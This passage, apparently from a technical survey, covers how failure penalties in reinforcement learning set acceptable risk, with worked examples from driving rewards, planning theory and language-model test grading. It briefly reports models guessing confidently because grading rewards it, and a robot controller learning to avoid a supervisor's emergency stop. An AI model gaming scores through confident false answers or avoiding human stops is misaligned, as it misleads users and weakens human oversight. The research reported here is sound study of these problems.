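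When choices are continuous, there may be no threshold above which raising the penalty stops changing behavior. Suppose a driver can choose any amount of caution x, which adds x to the total being minimized, and the chance of a crash is e^(−x). With a crash penalty of p, the total is x + p·e^(−x), which is lowest when x = ln p. The chance of a crash is then 1/p, so raising the penalty from a thousand to a million lowers it from one in a thousand to one in a million. Under the lexicographic ranking, no choice of x is best, because more caution always lowers the risk.

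Kolobov and colleagues compared the two versions on 21 standard planning problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. They knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, so they looked at each problem and guessed. A penalty of 500 was enough for every problem, and solving the finite version was at least ten times faster. Raising the penalty to 500 million increased the solving time by no more than half. The increase stayed this small because a program recognised most dead ends immediately. Without that program, and with every cost estimate starting at zero, the solving time rose by orders of magnitude, because a planner may have to raise its estimate for a dead end one unit at a time until it reaches the penalty.

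### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues, whose bound for worlds without chance appeared in the previous section, tried to replace this guesswork with a formula. They wanted a penalty that makes every optimal controller as unlikely to fail as possible, whatever the task. They call the smallest such penalty the *Minmax penalty*. The 2023 version of *ROSARL* gives its value, as a reward for entering an unsafe state, as

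(R_min − R_max) × D/C.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. D is the *diameter*, the longest average time to finish among controllers that eventually finish. C is the *controllability*, the smallest nonzero difference that changing the controller can make to the chance of failure.

In the two-move world, where failing takes one move and reaching the goal takes two, C is 1 because a controller either fails or doesn't. The diameter is 2 and each move subtracts 1 from the reward, so the formula gives 2, the same as the earlier bound.

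Now suppose the first move has the opposite effect one time in five. A controller that heads for the goal fails 20% of the time, and one that heads for the unsafe state fails 80% of the time, so C is 0.6. The controller that heads for the goal is slower, taking 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 moves on average. The formula now gives 1.8/0.6 = 3.

The formula follows the same reasoning as the factory example. A switching point is an extra cost divided by a reduction in the chance of failure. If the range of task rewards includes zero, the extra cost can't be more than (R_max − R_min) × D, and the reduction can't be less than C. Dividing the largest possible cost by the smallest possible reduction gives a number that no switching point can exceed, so any larger penalty is enough. Because the formula is so general, the penalty can become enormous. If two controllers differ in their chance of failure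 by one in a million, the formula multiplies the penalty by at least a million.

The second half of the theorem printed in 2023, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal controller unsafe for every task, can't be right. A counterexample is the earlier two-move world without chance, now with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for the first move towards it. The formula gives a penalty of 10.1 × 2 = 20.2. But even with no penalty, going to the goal returns 9.9 and entering the unsafe state returns 0, so the optimal controller is safe.

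The intended claim may be weaker, namely that for every smaller penalty, at least one task with rewards in the same range has an unsafe optimal controller. This holds in the two-move world without chance, where failing is optimal if every move has a reward of −1 and the penalty is 1.9. It does not hold in the slippery version, where moves can go wrong. There, any penalty above about 2.33 is enough even with the least favourable rewards between −1 and 0, but the formula gives 3.

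In a later version, a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give lower and upper bounds for the Minmax penalty instead of equating it with a formula. They state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is both exact and fast for large problems. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical rule instead. The learning program tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. The rule has no separate term for controllability, but chance still affects the penalty indirectly, because a state beside a hazard has a lower value if the machine is likely to slip.

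### Strict priority and the continuity axiom

All of these methods are ways of making the chance of failure count for more than cost. Whether it should always count for more is a separate question. The case for an infinite penalty can be set out in four steps:

1. Some failures are so bad that no ordinary gain justifies any increase in their probability, however small.
2. With a finite penalty p, a gain of g justifies an increase in probability of up to g/p.
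3. So the penalty for these failures can't be finite.
4. An infinite penalty gives every controller that might fail the same score, so the objective has to compare chances of failure first and use reward only to break ties.

The second step is arithmetic, and the fourth repeats the Everest problem. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the first.

The first step conflicts with *continuity*, an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey this and a few other axioms chooses as if maximising the average of a number assigned to each outcome. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a parcel that arrives a minute early, B a parcel that arrives on time, and C a fatal accident. Continuity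 then implies that the faster delivery is exactly as good as the ordinary one at some chance of death above zero, and better at any smaller chance.

Many people find this unacceptable, and the objection is old. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), a paper on decision theory, remarks that practically every textbook mentions it. The paper discusses a version due to the philosopher Larry Temkin, who considers a series of yearly incomes that starts above a million dollars and falls a dollar at a time to zero. Temkin thinks people intuitively accept that a large enough chance of gaining a dollar can make up for a small risk of losing one, but also that, for someone who is well off, no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of losing everything.

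Temkin argues that continuity in the extreme case follows from continuity in the easy ones. If, at every level of income, an even chance of gaining or losing a dollar is exactly as good as staying put, a person with a million dollars can swap that income for an even gamble between $1,000,001 and $999,999. They can then swap the $999,999 for another even gamble, and so on. After enough swaps, the million dollars is exactly as good as a gamble that leaves the person with $1,000,001 almost every time and nothing about one time in a million. To resist this conclusion, a person has to reject one of the small trades, deny that equally good things can replace each other in a gamble, or deny that the comparisons carry over from one step to the next.

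Another objection is that someone who turns down every small gain that carries a microscopic risk may give up a great deal over a lifetime and still avoid very little total risk. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* calls this objection challenging, but replies that a single decision can be reasonable even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy.

The reply may work for a person facing one unusual choice, but it doesn't much help the designer of a controller, because a controller is a policy applied to many choices. If a delivery robot takes 100,000 shortcuts, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident, the total chance of a fatal accident is about one in 10,000. The designer can calculate that total in advance and has to decide whether the time saved is worth the risk.

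Preferences can be coherent without satisfying continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) recounts Hausner's 1954 proof that preferences no single number can represent can still be represented by a list of numbers compared in order. The paper applies this result to reinforcement learning, with safety first on the list. In its four-step example, the optimal controller passes up a high reward on one side of a grid and goes the other way because that is safer. It must track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, whereas an ordinary controller needs only one quantity.

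The most damaging practical objection to strict priority is that the smallest difference in risk overrides everything else, and coherence does not answer it. A factory plan that fails 4.9999% of the time ranks above one that fails 5% of the time, even if it costs a thousand times as much. In a realistic problem, two controllers almost never have exactly the same chance of failure, so reward almost never affects the choice. The failure rates are also estimates. If an engineer measures a 5% failure rate from 10,000 simulated runs, the result will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, so the choice between controllers whose rates differ by less than that depends largely on luck.

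One reply is to ignore small differences. Suppose the designer treats any two controllers as equally safe if their chances of failure are within half a percentage point, and considers these three:

| Controller | Chance of failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 300 |
| B | 5.4% | 200 |
| C | 5.8% | 100 |

B beats A, because they count as equally safe and B is cheaper. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because the 0.8-point gap between them is too large for them to count as equally safe. These preferences form a cycle, so no controller is best.

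The designer can break the circle by comparing each controller only with the safest one available. A and B are then acceptable, and B wins on cost. But suppose someone adds a fourth controller that fails 4.8% of the time and costs 1,000. Only A and the new controller are now close enough to the safest, so A wins on cost, and an option that nobody would choose has changed the choice from B to A. A fixed limit on the failure rate, such as 5.5%, avoids both problems, but it returns the designer to a constraint and abandons strict priority, because differences in safety below the limit no longer count.

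These difficulties also arise outside safety engineering. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, recommending that people give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormously better. It may be *timid*, allowing them to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. If it is neither, it must allow them to prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Strict priority for safety is timid in this sense, and the half-point tolerance produces circular preferences.

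Beckstead and Thomas also show that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above any certain finite payoff. Similarly, under an infinite penalty, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure outweighs any certain finite loss. They add that it is unclear how much difference this makes in ordinary situations. It would make a large difference to a controller whose every action carries some chance of disaster, because only that chance would affect what it does.

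*VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on an online forum, calls continuity the biggest weakness of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as a guide to how people should choose, but also considers it not very limiting. The axiom requires only that some chance of disaster be small enough to accept, and that chance could be one in a trillion trillion. A designer who thinks a failure is terrible can therefore keep continuity and assign failure a very large penalty. For example, if costs are in dollars and the penalty is $1 billion, the optimal controller will spend up to $1,000 to reduce the chance of failure by one in a million, but at most a tenth of a cent to reduce it by one in a trillion. Large differences in risk then dominate and negligible ones don't, without any tolerance or limit. The designer does have to choose the size of the penalty, which strict priority seemed to make unnecessary.

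## The level of risk a penalty accepts

Every finite failure penalty implies an acceptable chance of failure, even if the designer has never worked out what it is. Suppose a machine can do nothing, which is safe and worth 0, or attempt a task, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and −P if it fails. If the attempt fails with probability f, its expected value is

(1 − f) − f·P,

which is above 0 only when f is below 1/(1 + P). With a penalty of 10, the optimal controller makes the attempt at any chance of failure up to 9%. With a penalty of 1,000, it does so up to about 0.1%. A designer who wants the limit to be one in a million needs a penalty of 999,999.

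The chance of failure at which the risky action and the safe default are equally good is the *indifference point*. For any three returns, it equals

(success − default) / (success − failure).

Multiplying all three returns by the same number doesn't change the indifference point, so the size of a penalty means little without the other two returns. A penalty of 50 gives an indifference point of 0.02% if success is worth 0.01 and the default 0, but 67% if success is worth 100. Lowering the value of the default also raises the indifference point. If success is worth 1 and failure −10, changing the return for doing nothing from 0 to −1 doubles the indifference point from 9% to 18%.

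### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this arithmetic to published work. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten closely, writing to the authors for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that reaches the destination. (In the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible.)

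| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| City driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Junction crossing, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through crowds, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
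| City driving from camera images, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

In seven of the nine papers, the crash has a higher return than staying parked, usually because the collision penalty is tiny compared with what the car earns for moving. The 2017 city reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the amount the car earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The 2018 city reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second. The penalty would have to exceed 17,000 points to make the crash worse than parking. One of the seven papers was about a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

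These returns leave out discounting because Knox and colleagues regard it as an aid to learning, not as part of the task. Including it can make the problem worse. The 2018 city study used a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and the crash comes 300 steps into the trip, so discounting shrinks the penalty to almost nothing when it is valued from the start.

The junction study is simple enough to work through by hand. Its reward subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, adds 1 for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car waits for the full time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three returns are then:

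- arriving: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

The indifference point is a crash rate of (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 16.5%. Under this reward, a car that crashes on 16% of its crossings scores higher than one that never sets off.

To compare the indifference point with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance per collision. At that point, the car completes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, crossings for every crash. It also covers half a crossing on the trip that ends in the crash, which makes 5.56 crossings per collision. They estimate that a crossing is six lane widths, or about 20 metres, so the reward accepts one collision about every 110 metres.

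Much of this tolerance comes from the penalty for waiting. If parking returned 0, the indifference point would be 7.3%. The study also included junctions where the car's view was blocked, with a time limit of 60 seconds. Parking there returns −3, so the indifference point rises to 35% if the crossing still takes 4 seconds, although a driver who can't see the traffic should presumably accept less risk.

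The strictest of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, the 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed and comes to about 2,330 at the speed that Knox and colleagues assume, 1.35 metres per second. The indifference point is 3.8% for a 40-metre trip, or one collision every 1.02 km. (Their appendix prints −515.71 as the return for the crash. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which reproduces the published result.)

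The human benchmark is the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, multiplied by 37 to allow for drunkenness. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Even the LeTS-Drive reward ranks driving above parking at about 2,000 times the teenager's crash rate, which implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between crashes. To require driving as safe as the teenager's, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

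The comparison is rough because the human figures include only police-recorded crashes, while a simulator may count every contact. Even so, underreporting would explain the gap only if drivers had about 2,000 unrecorded collisions for every recorded one.

The indifference point marks the worst driving that still scores better than staying parked. A high one does not mean that the trained car will crash that often, because the optimal controller may drive much more safely if doing so loses little reward. At the junction, waiting one more second loses 0.05 points, while a crash scores 10.9 points less than a successful crossing. The optimal car therefore waits if the extra second lowers its chance of crashing by more than about half a percentage point. This is still reckless by human standards, since the car would not wait a second to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash.

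### The other sanity checks

The comparison with a parked car and the indifference point are two of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose for reward functions. A third is for reward shaping, extra rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the eight papers they examined closely showed that it was harmless. A fourth check is for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress repeatedly. They found no blatant loopholes, perhaps because designers had already removed them by trial and error. A reward that fails any of these four checks has a fault.

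Failing one of the other four checks is only a warning of a possible problem. The reward may leave out an outcome that matters, such as passengers' comfort, or count the same outcome twice, as when a designer penalises both collisions and repair costs. The designer may have chosen the reward by trial and error, or the published description may be incomplete. Only one of the ten papers included full details of the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step.

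Trial and error may explain why the penalties are so small. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved well enough. A designer who works this way looks at how the car drives in the simulator and never has to decide what crash rate would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues add that the resulting numbers may suit only the learning algorithm and test conditions the designer used.

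### Whether a realistic penalty would keep the car parked

Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties small. An untrained controller crashes often, so under a realistic penalty it would correctly learn that it is not safe enough to drive. It might then stop moving and never improve.

Suppose again that arriving is worth 1 and staying parked is worth 0. A beginner that crashes on 20% of its trips does better by staying parked if the penalty is above 4. Once it crashes on only 1% of trips, it does better by driving at any penalty below 99. With a penalty of 999,999, it does better by staying parked until its crash rate falls below one in a million, which no beginner can achieve.

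*DriveMind* (2025) describes a related problem in which the reward consists only of a collision penalty, so the best strategy is often to stay still. Changing the size of the penalty would not help, because the indifference point is zero for any penalty if arriving is worth no more than parking.

Knox and colleagues reply that the objection confuses the task with the way a controller learns it. The true reward describes what people want from the car, so it should not depend on how well the car currently drives. A designer can start training from a controller that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. In the example, the penalty would stay below 4 for the beginner and could approach 99 when the crash rate reached 1%.

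This is a good answer to the claim that the final penalty has to be small, but it does not show that the gradual method works in practice. Knox and colleagues did not test the method, and they list an empirical demonstration as future work.

They also suggest choosing the true value by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If a completed trip is worth $20 more than staying parked and a fatal crash costs $11.6 million, the indifference point is one fatal crash in about 580,000 trips. The designer can then compare that rate with what passengers, regulators and other road users would accept, and raise the penalty if the rate is too high.

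### Driving rewards since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same weaknesses three years later. The simplest safety term in the papers they reviewed is a fixed penalty for any collision, which is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They consider such penalties hard to interpret because their effect depends on the size of every other term in the reward. They also repeat an example from Knox and colleagues, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the total penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for crashing into it. With the junction reward and no time limit or discounting, that would take 200 seconds.

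Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity, together with a continuous measure of risk such as time to collision. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a wide range of terms that designers use, including penalties for short times to collision and for jerky steering, and a small bonus for each step without a collision. If a parked car also receives that bonus, the bonus makes the safe default more attractive and so lowers the indifference point.

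No later audit seems to have recalculated indifference points for newer rewards, but some recent papers give enough numbers for a rough estimate. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets the final reward at 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking is worth 0 and only these rewards count, the indifference point is 71% for hitting a vehicle and 62.5% for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The reward also includes points for speed and progress, which would probably raise both figures.

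Other designers choose the penalty at random. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) trained simulated cars that receive a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint they reach. The penalty for colliding with another vehicle is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second therefore ranges from zero to 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. Sisask et al. vary the weights to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver. The controller receives the weights as inputs, so a single network can learn to drive at many levels of caution.

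Even the most cautious setting is not very strict. If reaching the next waypoint earns 0.25 and a collision carries a penalty of 2, the indifference point is an 11% chance of collision per waypoint. The true figure is lower because, at high weights, a collision also ends the drive, so the car loses all its later waypoints. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a similar reward, with 1 point for reaching the goal and a collision weight of up to 3. For a collision at very low speed, these values give an indifference point of at least 25%.

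*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) addresses the problem that made crashing attractive in the audit. It scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces the chunk's whole return with −5. The car therefore earns nothing for the progress it made in that chunk, although it keeps what it earned in earlier ones.

In these few papers, designers have changed the form of the collision penalty more than its size relative to the reward for driving. The papers are not a representative sample, and a system may have safeguards outside its reward.

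### Wrong answers from language models

A language model has a similar choice between answering a question and saying it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, the failure penalty is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked used this kind of grading.

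They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while abstaining still earns 0. A model that is right with probability c then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is above t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67%.) This is the formula from the start of the section, with an indifference point of 1 − t.

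Many school examinations have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance examination and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want tests for language models to state the penalty in each question, as examinations do in their instructions. The harm from an error varies too much for one unstated penalty to suit every use. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the example that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the question states the penalty, a single model can in principle do well at every threshold.

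A penalty can change which system scores highest. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that look up documents before they respond, and subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. Under this rule, a system that answers everything and gets 85% right scores 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 per question. One that gets 70% right, gets 5% wrong and declines the rest scores 0.5, although its accuracy is lower. The systems were not told about the penalty, because the aim was to measure how they behave as sold.

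### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This removed many errors but also some correct answers, so it lowered the models' accuracy under ordinary grading. A developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it.

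When the question included the scoring rule, all four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, according to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026). But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining every time. They adjusted to the penalty in the right direction but still answered too many questions that they got wrong.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used harsher penalties, telling 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. According to Moon's summary, stating the penalty changed how often the models abstained, but by less than the rule required.

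Moon's own experiment distinguishes following a stated threshold from merely abstaining often. It tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by 0.8 points with it. A model that followed the threshold would abstain at least as often at a higher one, unless the threshold changed how confident it was.

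Some of this could be because the models misjudge their own accuracy, so Moon also told them how likely their answer was to be right and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.31 and 0.46, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained. Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

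Developers can also apply the penalty during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty λ teaches the model only one threshold, λ/(1 + λ), so a developer who needs a different one generally has to retrain. The paper instead trains with explicit confidence targets and reports fine control over the target with little loss of general ability.

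Moon had less success with a simpler version of this idea. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when asked to keep its reply short. Another version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 75% it still did no better than a model that always abstains.

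A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose estimate exceeded the threshold. This method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, it scored clearly higher than the models did with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less familiar subjects, the estimates were too high, and at a threshold of 75% the method scored worse than always abstaining.

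## What large penalties do to learning

In theory, a failure penalty can be any size above the threshold, because the optimal controller never incurs it. But a learning program has to find that controller by trial and error, and may incur the penalty often before it does. A larger penalty makes the program's estimates noisier and can lead it to avoid actions it needs to learn about. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

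### Noise and scale

Suppose a delivery robot has a shortcut that ends in a crash once in 1,000 trips, and the crash penalty is 1,000 points. The average penalty is then 1 point per trip. But a program that tries the shortcut 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no crash and estimating the average penalty as zero. If it sees one crash, its estimate is 10 points per trip, which is ten times too high. Measuring the average penalty to within about 0.1 points takes around 100,000 trips. With a crash penalty of 10 points, it takes around 10 trips.

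A large penalty can also dominate the training of a neural network. Training usually adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its value estimates and targets calculated from experience. If the estimate for a crash is wrong by 10 points and the estimate for a safe route is wrong by 0.1, the crash error counts 10,000 times as much. The adjustments therefore mostly correct the crash estimate, but they also shift the estimates for safe routes because the same network produces them all. Large positive rewards may cause similar trouble. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a study of simulated robots, suggests that widely varying value estimates can make a controller repeat high-valued actions for long periods and explore poorly.

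Classical penalty methods have a related problem called *ill-conditioning*, where the penalty makes the objective much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose a program minimises x² + λy², where x² stands for the task and λy² for the penalty, by repeatedly stepping downhill. The best answer is x = y = 0 for any positive λ, but as λ grows, the program has to take smaller steps to avoid overshooting in y, which slows progress in x. If it uses the step size that brings y to zero at once, reducing x by a factor of 1,000 takes 66 steps when λ is 10 and about 6,900 when λ is 1,000. *Augmented Lagrangian* methods reduce this problem by adjusting the penalty as they go, keeping it small but large enough to approach the constrained solution.

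Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the effect of penalty size in their lava world. The robot starts beside a lava square and has to get around a wall to reach the goal. A quarter of the time, a random move replaces the one it chose. They trained it with penalties from 0 to 5 and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. With small penalties the robot often ended up in the lava, while large ones made it safer but slower to learn. The published results are on a normalised scale, so they don't show how much extra training a given reduction in failures requires.

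The program in this experiment stored a separate estimate for each state and action, so the delay can't come from a neural network. Noise probably causes part of the delay. If the robot can move in four directions, it slips into the lava from an adjacent square about one time in 16. Each new experience moves the program's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. At a penalty of 5, these random falls make the estimate fluctuate by about 0.28 points, nearly three times the penalty for a step, which makes it hard to learn whether a short detour is worthwhile. At a penalty of 1, the estimate fluctuates by only about 0.06 points.

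### Penalties that stop exploration

Even a tiny penalty can prevent learning if the controller has to make mistakes to discover what works. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) used a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the player back, so the player has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. Reaching the end earns 1 point. Adding a penalty of 1/128 of a point for each step off the path doesn't change the best strategy, because a player who knows the path never steps off it. But with the penalty, the success rates of all five types of network with a memory, which had been between 14% and 20%, fell to zero.

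The trained players settled in places where they incurred no penalty. A beginner who takes 30 wrong steps loses about 0.23 points, so exploring is worse than standing still unless it succeeds at least 23% of the time. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions, the two best types of network succeeded 55% to 59% of the time despite the penalty, about as often as with the bonus and no penalty.

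*Trajectory First* (2025) reports a similar failure in a task where a robot must press a button. With a much larger collision penalty, a standard method trained controllers that never touched the button. The paper's method first finds high-reward movements and starts training from them. All of its controllers pressed the button, although they earned less reward than those trained with the smaller penalty.

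### Ending the episode after a failure

Designers often end an episode as soon as the machine fails, which changes the machine's incentives even without a failure penalty. The learning target for an action is normally r + γV(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the action ends the episode, the target is r alone. Ending the episode therefore acts as an extra penalty of γV(s′), or a bonus if V(s′) is negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning programs, isolates this effect in a three-state world, where a program does best to continue if each step earns 1 point and to stop at once if each step loses 1.

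*DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to copy human movements and ended an episode when a character fell. The character received no reward for the remaining time, which discouraged falling. Ending the episode also kept the early training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

In other tasks the implicit penalty can be too strong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a robot whose human supervisor can press an emergency stop. Ending the episode at each stop made the controller avoid stops above all else, even when a stop carried no explicit penalty, and its success rate fell sharply. The remedy was to keep γV(s′) in the learning target after a stop.

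Hao's robot arm probably had the opposite incentive in preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, because crashing early spared it later losses. It collided every time in those runs. Even a much larger penalty might not have changed that. With a collision penalty of 10, an arm that hits a pillar on the fifth step loses only about 11 points, while an arm that hovers 20 centimetres from the goal for a full episode loses about 16 after discounting. When collisions no longer ended the episode, controllers that also had no reward term for distance to the pillars reached the goal safely in 92.5% of test episodes. This result fits the explanation, which Hao did not test directly.

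*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) proposes a compromise for robot navigation. The program treats a collision as the end of the episode when it calculates the learning target, so the target is just the penalty. But the robot continues from where it hit the obstacle instead of returning to the start.

### Forgetting why failure was bad

A controller that has learned to avoid failure stops producing examples of it, and a neural network can then forget what those examples taught it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this in the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains on a store of recent experiences. As new experiences push the old failures out of the store, nothing keeps the estimated values of dangerous states low, and the controller drifts back towards those states until it fails again. A larger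 penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty disappears from the training data along with the failures.

One demonstration of the problem uses a player on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player earns more for standing higher but dies by stepping off either end. A simple, good strategy is to go right below a certain height and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edges, but with further training it ended up always going right.

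Their solution adds a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last k states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of each, so failures stay in the training data however rare they become. It then subtracts λF(s′) from the DQN's learning target, where F is the estimated probability and λ, the fear factor, scales the penalty.

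On the hill, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every controller with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Training the ordinary DQN more often on its stored catastrophes did not help. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, however, some controllers with a short warning period kept failing. The fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when failure was already unavoidable. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a longer warning period, k = 20, for this task.

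The results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the fear model raised the score and reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the one with a fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score, but the player died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the game offers enough points to make dying worthwhile.

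They also proved a limit on how much an accurate fear model can reduce average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best controller spends a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the loss is at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 1%, this bound is 0.4, out of a maximum average reward of 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if good behaviour almost never comes close to danger.

The original fear model needs real failures to learn from. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a few image sequences showing dangerous behaviour. A memory network compares the controller's recent views with these examples and generates a penalty when they are similar. The controller learned to avoid fatal mistakes in a simulated world that ends the episode after such a mistake but gives no penalty of its own. Changing the threshold for this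 penalty produced excessive avoidance, which Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders.

### Raising or learning the penalty

Lipton and colleagues found that training with large fear factors was more stable when they increased the factor gradually. On the hill, they raised it from 0 to 40 over the first 1,000 steps. This somewhat supports Knox and colleagues' proposal to raise collision penalties as a car improves, though Lipton and colleagues give no figures comparing a gradual increase with a full penalty from the start.

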